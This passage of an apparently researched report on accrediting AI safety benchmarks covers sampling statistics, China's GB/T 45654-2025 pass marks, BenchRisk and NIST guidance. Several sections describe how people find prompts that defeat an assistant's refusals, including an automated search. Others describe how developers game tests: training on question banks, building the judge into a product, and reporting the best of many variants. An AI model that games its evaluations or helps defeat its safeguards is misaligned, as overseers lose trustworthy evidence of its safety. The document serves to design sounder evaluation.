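The NIST team tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the science questions in GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave the narrowest margins of error. The common practice of dividing the standard deviation by √n gave valid but wide margins for generalized accuracy, and margins that were too wide for accuracy on the fixed items. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not over the wider population. A leaderboard could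 therefore correctly rank one model above another on those questions without giving a buyer good reason to expect it to do better on new ones.

The model also shows where the uncertainty comes from. The systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. Compared with the logical arguments, the table problems produced more consistent answers to any one question but more variation in performance between questions. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to add more table problems and repeat trials on the logical arguments. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so an authority shouldn't assume that experts can tell which prompts will be hard for an AI system.

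It is less clear how much a mixed model would help with the violent-crime suite. Models get many questions wrong on the capability benchmarks, which gives the method plenty of data about difficulty. Six failures in 1,200 would reveal very little about the difficulty of individual prompts, so the result would depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution, especially its tail, where the hard prompts are. The plain count gives a bound without that assumption, so it seems the safer basis for a pass mark when failures are rare.

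### Users who search for failures

A random sample of prompts measures how often a model fails on average, but a criminal who wants help will look for the prompts that work. At a failure rate of 0.5%, someone who tries 100 different prompts at random has about a 39% chance of getting usable help at least once, if the attempts are independent. People who search also learn from each refusal and copy what has worked for others, which improves their chances.

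Suppose a disguise defeats the assistant every time, but only 1 in 10,000 prompts in the tester's population uses it. A random sample of 1,200 would miss it about 89% of the time. Then somebody posts the disguise online. Once about 1 in 200 requests for help with violent crime uses it, the assistant's failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% and the claim is false, although neither the assistant nor the suite has changed. The calculation was correct for the mix of prompts the tester sampled, but people now send a different mix.

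Search can be automated too. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* describes a program that takes an easy request, combines it with two "skills" that change how it reads, and keeps the combinations on which the model passes about half the time. Finding many such prompts would not contradict a 0.5% failure rate on a random sample, because the program selects prompts that the model often fails. A claim about determined users would need a test that gives attackers a stated amount of time, skill and computing power and measures how often they succeed. The certificate for the example suite should state that its 1 in 100 figure refers to requests like those in the sample.

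### Pass marks in a Chinese national standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical pass marks for AI safety. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the full text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the official filing that these services need.

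It defines safe output as output free of 31 listed risks. The first eight, listed as violations of "socialist core values", start with incitement to subvert state power and include harming the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations such as breach of copyright; harm to people's health, reputation or privacy; and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The Chinese word *ānquán* in the title means both "safety" and "security". CSET (2025) concluded that an earlier draft was primarily about preventing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A pass therefore supports a claim about safety only in this broad and partly political sense.

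An appendix sets out three tests of a model's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 that people check, and 1,000 that software checks | At least 90% of answers free of all the risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

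The third test guards against excessive caution. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing everything near a sensitive topic. Providers have to update all three question banks at least once a month. Training data must also meet pass marks. At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable when people check them, and at least 98% of a larger sample when software does. The 90% mark is a requirement in the main text, whereas the two refusal marks appear only in the appendix, which the standard labels "for reference".

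None of the marks comes with a confidence bound. The next table gives the chance that a service would pass with the smallest permitted sample, assuming the questions are drawn at random from a large population.

| True performance | Safe content: 90% of 1,000 | Refusal: 95% of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points below the mark | 3% | 10% |
| 1 point below | 17% | 28% |
| Exactly at the mark | 53% | 57% |
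| 1 point above | 88% | 85% |
| 2 points above | 99% | 98% |

The figures for the third test mirror those for refusal, so a service that wrongly refuses 6% of harmless questions has a 28% chance of passing it. If the results were independent, a service one point better than each of the three marks would pass all three tests only about 63% of the time, and the second check of safe content would lower that further. The tests therefore separate clearly good services from clearly bad ones but are unreliable within a point or so of the marks. To be 95% confident that the true rate of safe content was above 90%, an assessor would need to see at least 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000.

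A more serious weakness is that the 90% pools all 31 risks. Only 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions need to cover the risk that includes violence, obscenity and pornography. About 25 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a service could fail them all, fail 75 other questions, and still pass. A pass is therefore no evidence for a claim like the one about violent crime. However, the 90% applies to the model's raw output, before any filters, so what users see may be considerably safer.

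### Who writes the questions and who runs them

The provider first writes its own question bank and tests its own model. It then files the questions, a safety assessment and other documents with the authorities. Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the next steps. The provider hands over test accounts, some with its moderation filters and some without. The provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the documents and runs technical tests, and then the national office does its own review. A company that fails at the provincial stage can revise its documents or adjust the model and submit again. A company that passes both stages gets a filing number to display.

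Officials therefore don't just take the company's word for its score. But Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, found no official information on what the regulators test. Some of the lawyers said the regulator outsources the testing to third parties. They also described repeated rounds of fine-tuning until officials were satisfied, and one said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company just adjusts its model and tries again. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. The government doesn't publish unsuccessful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

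Because each company writes its own questions, 93% at one firm may mean less than 91% at another. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that a model's raw average depends on how hard the questions used are, while an ability estimate that accounts for difficulty generalizes much better to new questions. Regulators could make this adjustment only if they had results from several models on some of the same questions. A common test may be coming. Chen reported in July that Chinese authorities have started building a state-led safety benchmark (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

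### Preparing for the test

Among other optional measures, the standard suggests building a bank of risky test questions, using it to optimise the model, and then testing again. It does not require the provider to keep these questions separate from the ones it uses for its safety assessment. If a provider trains on the same 2,000 questions that it later samples, the sample is no longer a random draw from the questions the model might be asked, and the calculations above can't be used to estimate how the model would answer new ones.

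Companies can also buy help preparing for tests. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies in China that help companies train chatbots to pass the government's ideological tests. A writer for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* posed as a student startup and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing, and some offered a refund if it failed. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days but left optimising the model to the customer, so at least part of this market sells paperwork rather than help with the model.

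Companies feel pressure to prepare partly because they don't know the regulator's criteria. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an article in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told reporters that the company failed its first audit for no clear reason. It asked its peers, did "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and passed the second time.

None of these accounts shows that a service passed while remaining unsafe. Preparation can produce real improvement. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage citing researchers outside China who find Chinese chatbots often safer than American models by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the test from those of filtered training data and other rules.

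Comparing scores on the filed questions with scores on fresh ones would give better evidence, but companies publish very little. As China Economic Review reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. Companies may have run many more tests in private. Outsiders can't tell whether most services clear the 90% mark easily or score within a point of it, where the result depends largely on which questions the sample included.

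## How can validation for an intended use be documented and reviewed?

Before accrediting a suite, an authority would need a written record of why a score on it supports the safety claim, and people other than its developers would have to check that record. Researchers have published schemes for reviewing benchmarks, and governments have drafted guidance on what testers should document. Neither the schemes nor the guidance were written for accreditors, but together they cover much of what the record would need.

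### BenchRisk

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) assess benchmarks the way engineers assess the reliability of an aircraft. They list the ways a benchmark can fail, estimate how bad each failure would be, and check what precautions are in place. They define a failure mode as a way a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real decision. By working through the public documents of 26 popular language-model benchmarks, they collected 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are steps that make a failure less likely or less harmful. They call the resulting scoring scheme BenchRisk.

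The failure modes fall under five dimensions. In the violent-crime suite, correctness would suffer if the judge passed harmful answers that open with an apology, consistency if there were too few prompts for a stable score, and comprehensiveness if the prompts left out poisoning. Intelligibility would suffer if buyers thought the score also covered fraud. Longevity covers how the other four decay over time, for instance because developers train on the prompts.

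Each failure mode starts with a severity between 0 and 1, which McGregor and colleagues set by expert judgement, and a likelihood of 1, the worst case. Every mitigation that a benchmark's authors have adopted removes a fixed fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both. The benchmark then earns credit for the risk that has gone:

credit = starting severity − (remaining severity × remaining likelihood)

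One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Its severity is 0.8, in the top band, which covers failures that could make a benchmark useless. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts on-demand evaluation, and BenchRisk treats this as cutting the likelihood of the failure by 0.7, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate scores 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 for this failure mode. WinoGrande, a public test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, scores 0 because it has no such restriction.

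Each further mitigation multiplies the likelihood by a fraction. If AILuminate adopted a second mitigation that halved the likelihood from 0.3 to 0.15, the credit would rise to only 0.68. Multiplying assumes that the mitigations work independently, which won't always be true. Two mitigations that both depend on the same few people keeping a secret could fail together.

Another failure mode, with a severity of 0.9, is that a developer builds the benchmark's own judge into its product. If the company in the running example got a copy of the violent-crime judge, it could run every answer through the judge before sending it and substitute a refusal for any answer the judge flags. The company would score 0 out of 1,200, but any harmful answers that the judge misses would still reach users. AILuminate gets 0.7 for keeping its judge private. WinoGrande gets 0.8 without secrecy because its "judge"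 is a list of correct answers to particular questions, which nobody has a legitimate reason to put into a product.

For each dimension, BenchRisk adds up the credits and rescales the total so that 0 means no known risk has been dealt with and 100 means all of it has. These are the scores for four of the benchmarks, with averages for all 26:

| | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
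| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Average of all 26 | 12 | 46 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 40 |

AILuminate came first, with a mean of 74 and a minimum of 51. Longevity was by far the weakest dimension. Only AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private, the closed version of a puzzle test, scored above 28, and six scored 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark developers' aims rather than carelessness. Most of the benchmarks came from academics, whose conferences strongly encourage them to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results.

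Comprehensiveness was also poor. Sixteen of the 26 had done nothing about the risk that the task is too broad for the prompts to cover. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since authors can raise their score by claiming to measure a narrower task.

### How far a BenchRisk score can be trusted

AILuminate's score of 74 means that it addresses roughly three quarters of the risk on BenchRisk's list, using weights chosen by a particular group of experts. It does not mean that AILuminate's results are right 74% of the time. The list is also incomplete, as the ARC puzzle test showed. ARC's organisers limited how often competitors could run the private version, but competitors still ran it about 10,000 times over four years, and the organisers now think entrants have overfitted to it. BenchRisk had an entry for unlimited runs but none for a very large limited number, so McGregor and colleagues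 proposed a new one.

Adding up failure modes into a single score is also a problem for accreditation. If a dimension had ten failure modes of equal severity, a benchmark that solved only nine would score 90, even if the tenth was fatal. McGregor and colleagues publish each benchmark's lowest dimension score as well as its mean, but neither reveals a gap within a dimension. A list of unsolved failure modes would be more useful to an authority than the score.

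Reviewers also disagree about what a benchmark's developers have done. Five of BenchRisk's authors separately scored BBQ, the test of social bias. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, one dissented on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect. For the published scores, two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which may have removed some obvious mistakes. Even so, 0.53 is low for mostly yes-or-no questions about documented practices, and an authority would want more precisely worded questions before a company's sales depended on the answers.

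The scheme's maintainers do not require benchmark authors to provide evidence that a mitigation is in place, and they expect authors' scores for their own benchmarks to replace outside scores over time. They reasonably argue that authors know things the public documents leave out, and that a claim in a research paper is no better evidence than the same claim made directly to a reviewer. This approach works for a voluntary scheme meant mainly to help authors find their own weak points. It would not work for accreditation, because a suite's author would have a reason to claim that every mitigation is in place. An inspector would need to see access logs and contracts before accepting a statement that nobody outside has had the prompts.

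Some of BenchRisk's authors also helped write three of the benchmarks it scores: AILuminate, BBQ and MLC 0.5, AILuminate's predecessor. The scheme began as a list of problems that people found in MLC 0.5 and grew while they fixed those problems for AILuminate, so it is unsurprising that AILuminate scores well. The overlap doesn't guarantee a good score, since MLC 0.5 got only 41. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably covers the early benchmarks' mitigations best, which favours those benchmarks, and that it may miss failures specific to later ones. They also expect scores for other groups' benchmarks to be too low wherever those groups took precautions without documenting them.

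The most useful check would test whether benchmarks with high scores mislead people less. McGregor and colleagues tried something close to this for longevity, comparing how quickly AI systems overtook human performance on seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI-Private lasted longest, as its score would predict, but they say seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions from.

### BetterBench and the case for openness

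BetterBench, an older scheme that Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, assesses how well a benchmark is designed, implemented, documented and maintained. One of its criteria is that other people can get the test data or the means of generating it, whereas on BenchRisk a benchmark loses much of its longevity score if its data is published.

BetterBench is for researchers who compare methods and need to reproduce one another's results. BenchRisk is for people deciding whether to rely on a model, who may never read the documentation and whose supplier may have trained the model on the test. The two schemes share an author, Reuel, and BenchRisk took 19 of its mitigations from BetterBench.

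McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BetterBench and BenchRisk scores on any dimension. They compared at most 26 benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship, but a high BetterBench score does not guarantee a high BenchRisk score. An authority that asked only for "a good benchmark" would get different answers depending on which scheme it used.

Secrecy has a drawback that BenchRisk's longevity score doesn't capture, because outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) includes an example from the work of the researchers who wrote it. They tested AI agents on τ-bench, a public simulation of customer service, and found that some of its answer keys were wrong. As a result, agents that had solved a task and were confident about it looked overconfident.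 Once the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved.

An independent reviewer therefore has to check a hidden suite in the public's place. The reviewer could read the prompts and redo a sample of the judge's decisions under a duty of confidentiality, then publish the number of errors found. The Canadian government takes a similar approach to test reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian position as maximum transparency about purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as jailbreaks and datasets on chemical weapons.

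### What official guidance asks testers to write down

Most of the recent guidance builds on AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmarks that NIST published in January 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft is voluntary and covers, in order, choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

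Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises what testers should record: what they are trying to measure, how somebody will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures that quality directly or is only a proxy for it. They should also give a margin of error and draw no conclusions beyond what the benchmark covers.

The distinction between direct measures and stand-ins matters for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the NIST centre behind the draft. A Scale researcher says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the aim was partly to learn how much a novice could gain from using a language model. Scale has run about 30 models on the questions. Unless novices also took part, a model's score is a stand-in for that gain, and the record should explain why higher scores are likely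 to mean larger gains.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guidance for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. It gives more detail on running a test. For every run, the tester should record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and the exact code version. Testers should also keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. With those logs, a reviewer of the violent-crime suite could reread any of the 1,194 answers that the judge passed.

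The network also warns against adjusting a test on the same items that produce the final score. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the result. If the testing body split its 1,200 prompts this way, it would have between 240 and 360 for the result. With 300, the company could support its claim only if the assistant had no failures, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would achieve that about 22% of the time. With 240, the upper bound would be 1.24% even if there were no failures, which is too high for the claim. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning items matters more. For a test of rare failures, it would be better to write a few hundred extra prompts for tuning and keep all 1,200 for the result.

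Under the network's guidance, testers should explain beforehand why a benchmark suits their purpose, but interpreting the results is out of scope. A tester could follow every step and thoroughly document how the assistant came to give 6 unsafe answers, without arguing that a buyer can learn anything from this about real customers. Following the guidance would mostly document the scoring step of Kane's validity argument and part of the generalisation step.

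A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers more of the argument. It came out in August and was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation uses the framework to assemble its own assessment from what NIST calls Events and Tools, which supply data on the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". In the last stage, the organisation works out what the results mean for its decision.

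NIST deliberately gives no standard list of tests in this draft. It warns, citing Goodhart's law, that a system tuned for a benchmark may not do well in the real world, and it recommends combining several methods. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, welcomes this approach but expects companies to turn the framework into a checklist anyway. Before relying on a result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test.

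NIST's framework leaves open the purpose, the measurements and the pass mark. That flexibility suits a company testing for its own benefit, but it makes accreditation difficult because two companies can follow the framework faithfully and produce assessments that nobody can compare. An accrediting authority would have to set all three for everyone.

Neither draft specifies who should approve the finished record. A third NIST draft, AI 300-1, on AI documentation, addresses false claims of compliance. Using it is voluntary, but NIST states that anyone who claims to conform to it must meet its requirements. A template for validation files could work the same way, giving reviewers definite requirements to check without a law requiring its use.

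### What commenters wanted added

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so most of the public ones are those the commenters released themselves.

The Princeton researchers mainly asked testers to measure reliability as well as average performance. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but the models became only slightly more consistent, more robust to rewording and better at predicting their own failures. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

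Repeated runs would help with the violent-crime suite. Suppose one assistant always fails on the same 6 prompts, and another fails half the time on 12 prompts. Both average 6 failures per run. The first assistant's developer can fix whatever its 6 prompts have in common. The second assistant can fail on twice as many prompts, any single run will show only about half of them, and a user who gets a refusal can often succeed by sending the same message again. A validation file that records only the total would not show this difference.

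The Princeton researchers also wanted reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. NIST's draft already mentions measuring worst-case behaviour, but only as an emerging practice.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other US civil rights and civil society groups worried more about what testers choose to measure. NFHA had examined whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race, and found that existing benchmarks weren't built to detect this. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups ask NIST to make testers document whether a chosen benchmark can detect discrimination. If it can't, a good score isn't evidence about whether the model discriminates. The equivalent for the violent-crime suite would be to show that assistants with a known weakness fail it. A testing body could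 remove an assistant's safeguards and check that its score gets much worse.

NFHA's own tests revealed two practical problems. First, the automatic scoring missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw answers. Second, the company behind a judge model may withdraw it, which breaks the test. A replacement judge might mark 9 answers where the old one marked 6, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The groups therefore want testers to have a written procedure for replacing the judge.

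AI 800-2 is aimed at technical staff, but The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that certifiers, regulators and insurers are also starting to rely on benchmark results. It asks NIST to address testing for certification and to consider readers without technical training. That would be a substantial addition, because an insurer that misreads a benchmark may be bound by the resulting policy until it expires, while a developer can run another benchmark the next day.

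### Keeping the record up to date

A file can become inaccurate within a year, and the people best placed to notice often have no reason to check it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The developers often didn't know whether or how people were using their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any company adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but gave up, partly for that reason.

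Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes that AI companies will absorb any prompt soon after he shares it, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes and treats writing new ones as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. They cited the expense and the lack of incentives, and one said the fresh data he would need was hard to get.

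The industry participants did not use published benchmarks for their own companies' safety decisions. They relied on attempts to break the system, logs of real use and complaints from users, all of which change as the product does. Companies rarely show this material to outsiders. Companies that apply for approval may therefore already have some of the best evidence for extrapolation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of five people, mostly from their own professional networks, can't show how common any of this is. They add that participants may have wanted to appear competent. If anything, that would make neglected maintenance look rarer than it is.

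Accreditation could supply some of the missing feedback. An accrediting authority would know who was using a suite and could require them to report suspicious results to the suite's owner. It could also charge a fee to pay for new prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as NIST collect reports on how people use benchmarks, and call for shared rules on when to revise or retire them.

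One of the triggers they propose, saturation, needs care in a safety test. Several of the developers said that people abandon a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that every model does very well and the scores no longer separate them. A saturated test is useless for ranking models, but a safety test with a pass mark doesn't need to rank them. If every assistant on the market gave usable help in fewer than 1 in 100 requests, they should all pass. When they do all pass, the authority should find out whether the assistants have improved or the prompts have leaked. Testing with new prompts based on the same written description would help to tell which.

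### A validation file for the violent-crime suite

The file below shows what an authority might approve for the running example. Like the example, its evidence is invented. The file is about the suite, so it would stay the same for every assistant tested. Medical regulators similarly approve a measuring tool for a stated use rather than for one drug.

| Entry | What the file records |
| --- | --- |
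| Suite | Version 1.0: 1,200 hidden prompts, a rubric and a judge model, each with its own version number. The testing body owns it. |
| Claim | In ordinary English chat, the assistant gives usable help with violent crime in fewer than 1 in 100 first requests for it. |
| Context of use | Buying and release decisions about general-purpose chat assistants. Excludes other languages, other crimes, assistants that can browse or run programs, and users who keep trying after a refusal. |
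| Pass mark | At most 4 unsafe answers, after experts have reread the marked answers and removed false alarms. |
| Evidence for scoring | Experts who could not see the judge's labels identified 300 unsafe answers from twelve assistants. The judge had missed 15 of them. Logs show that all prompts and answers arrived complete. |
| Evidence for generalisation | A written map of crimes, levels of detail and phrasings, from which the authors drew prompts at random, with no rewordings of the same request. A second batch of 1,200 gave scores within chance of the first. |
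| Evidence for extrapolation | Reviewers read 4,000 real first requests to two assistants. Usable help followed in 18 cases (0.45%), against 0.4% for the same assistants on the suite. |
| Evidence for the decision | A panel's reasons for choosing 1 in 100, with dissents. Each test report must also give the number of workable plans among the unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on 600 harmless prompts. |
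| Known failures | When users persisted after a refusal, about 2% of their requests got usable help. The judge tends to miss instructions inside fiction. Most of the 300 unsafe answers came from weak models, so it may miss more from strong ones. |
| Expiry | After 12 months. Sooner if prompts leak, if the judge model changes or disappears, or if a quarterly sample of real requests no longer resembles the prompts. No developer gets more than three scored runs. |
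| Review | Two reviewers with no stake in the suite or in any company that takes the test. They inspected the prompts, logs and access records, and wrote down their findings separately before comparing them. |

The company wanted its claim to cover all requests in ordinary English chat, but users who persisted got help about 2% of the time, so the file limits the claim to first requests. A company that passed could not honestly use the broader wording in its advertising, and a buyer worried about determined criminals would need a different test.

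The evidence also lowers the pass mark, from the 6 unsafe answers that sampling error alone would allow to 4, because the calculation must include the judge's misses. A judge that missed 15 of 300 could plausibly miss as many as 8%, and 4 unsafe answers in 1,200 could plausibly come from a rate of 0.85%. Dividing 0.85% by 0.92, the share the judge would then catch, gives about 0.92%, just inside the claim. A fifth unsafe answer would raise the figure above 1%. Each of the two bounds has 97.5% confidence, so together they have at least 95%. Under this stricter limit, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only about a third of the time.

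The company's assistant had 6 marked answers, so it would fail under this file unless the experts decided that at least two were false alarms.

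## Why does a valid test lose meaning when passing it is rewarded?

If public contracts depend on a pass, a company whose assistant fails will work on it and try again. The next score may be better because the assistant is safer, by chance, or because the company has learned what raises scores on the suite. The evidence in the validation file is little help in distinguishing these explanations, because it came from assistants that nobody had trained to pass this test.

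### Four ways the link weakens

Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's basic model, which is close to accreditation, a regulator cares about a goal it can't observe, so it accepts whatever scores above a threshold on some measure.

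The regressional effect comes from luck. If a score is true quality plus random error, anyone who picks high scorers picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. An authority that tests twenty assistants and recommends the top scorer should expect it to do somewhat worse on the next batch of prompts. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the four categories, suggests that the effect is just an unavoidable result of using an imperfect measure and arguably not what Goodhart's law is about. It still matters for accreditation, because an assistant that passes by luck gets the same certificate as one that is safe.

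An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The example suite's judge missed 15 of 300 known unsafe answers, or 5%. Suppose a company trains its assistant against a very similar judge until that judge marks almost no answers as unsafe. The training has removed the failures that these judges can detect, so most of those left are the kind they miss, such as instructions inside fiction. The 5% estimate was about right for ordinary assistants but is far below the suite's actual miss rate on this one.

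A valid test can lose meaning when someone intervenes to raise scores because they correlate with safety. For example, companies that do well on the suite may also be good at catching misuse because large safety teams help with both. If the authority then gives every company refusal examples to train on, scores will rise across the market, but no company will get better at catching misuse. High scores, which used to be a sign of a large safety team, will then mostly show which companies used the examples.

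An adversarial effect requires another party with its own goals. A company that buys leaked prompts, or builds a copy of the judge into its product, deliberately breaks the link between score and safety. Sometimes the regulator's own reward creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A scheme that gave developers credit for each safety flaw they fixed might encourage them to leave a few in the first version.

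These effects often occur together but need different remedies. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces the effect of luck but does very little about the other three.

### How much of a good score is luck

Suppose the assistants on the market have true failure rates that average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 1,200 prompts, chance gives each score a standard error of about 0.29 points. The best estimate of an assistant's true rate then lies between its score and the market average:

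expected true rate = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance in true rates between assistants, and E is the variance due to chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains a proof of a version of this formula for normally distributed quality and error. Here V / (V + E) is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.083), or about 0.52. An assistant that scores 0.5% looks half a percentage point better than average, but about half of that advantage is likely to be real, so its expected failure rate is 0.74%. With 4,800 prompts, about 81% of the advantage would be real and the expected rate would be 0.59%.

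A company can also manufacture luck. The calculations behind the pass mark assume that it takes the test once with one assistant. Suppose it instead prepares 27 variants, all equally safe, tests each one and reports only the best result. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, the chance that all 27 fall less than z standard errors above the true value is

Φ(z)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single score does. This reaches one half at z = 1.95. The average of the best score, which is slightly higher than this median, is 2.00 standard errors above the truth. Reporting the best of 27 therefore adds about two standard errors to a score without improving anything.

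On the violent-crime suite, variants with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would average 12 failures each, but the best of 27 would average about 6, which is the pass mark before the allowance for the judge's misses. The chance that at least one variant passes at that mark is about 71% with 27 variants, compared with 13% with three and 4.5% with one. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the advantage of testing many of them. On a fresh batch of prompts, the winning variant would average about 12 failures, like the others.

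### Dividing work between safety and the test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how workers divide their effort when a reward covers only part of the job. One of their examples is the American debate about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The paper mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom officials caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to a statewide test.

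Which side is right depends on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder for the teacher. If it doesn't, rewarding the teaching of basic skills needn't reduce the teaching of creative thinking. But if how hard the work is depends only on the teacher's total effort, a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the other.

A small model shows the difference for an AI developer. Let *a* be the improvement in real safety, measured in points of score, and let *g* be the points gained from test-specific fixes, such as training the assistant to recognise the suite's style of prompt. The score improves by *a* + *g*. The total work is a² + g²/4, so each further point of either kind takes more work than the last, and test-specific points take a quarter of the work of the same number of real ones. A point of real safety is worth *v* to the developer even without the suite, because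 it means fewer lawsuits and fewer unhappy customers. Accreditation adds a reward *b* for every point of score.

If the developer can pay for each kind of work separately, for instance by hiring more people, it chooses *a* and *g* to maximise

v·a + b·(a + g) − ½(a² + g²/4)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a = v + b and g = 4b. With v = 3 and b = 1, real safety rises from 3 to 4 while the score rises from 3 to 8, so only a fifth of the gain in score comes from improved safety.

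Now suppose the safety staff is fixed and can do only the 9 units of work it was doing before. The developer divides this work so that the last unit earns the same reward in either activity, so *g* / *a* = 4*b* / (*v* + *b*). With the same numbers, that ratio is 1, and *a* and *g* are both about 2.7.

| | Real safety | Test-specific points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for the score | 3 | 0 | 3 |
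| Reward, separate costs | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Reward, fixed budget | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

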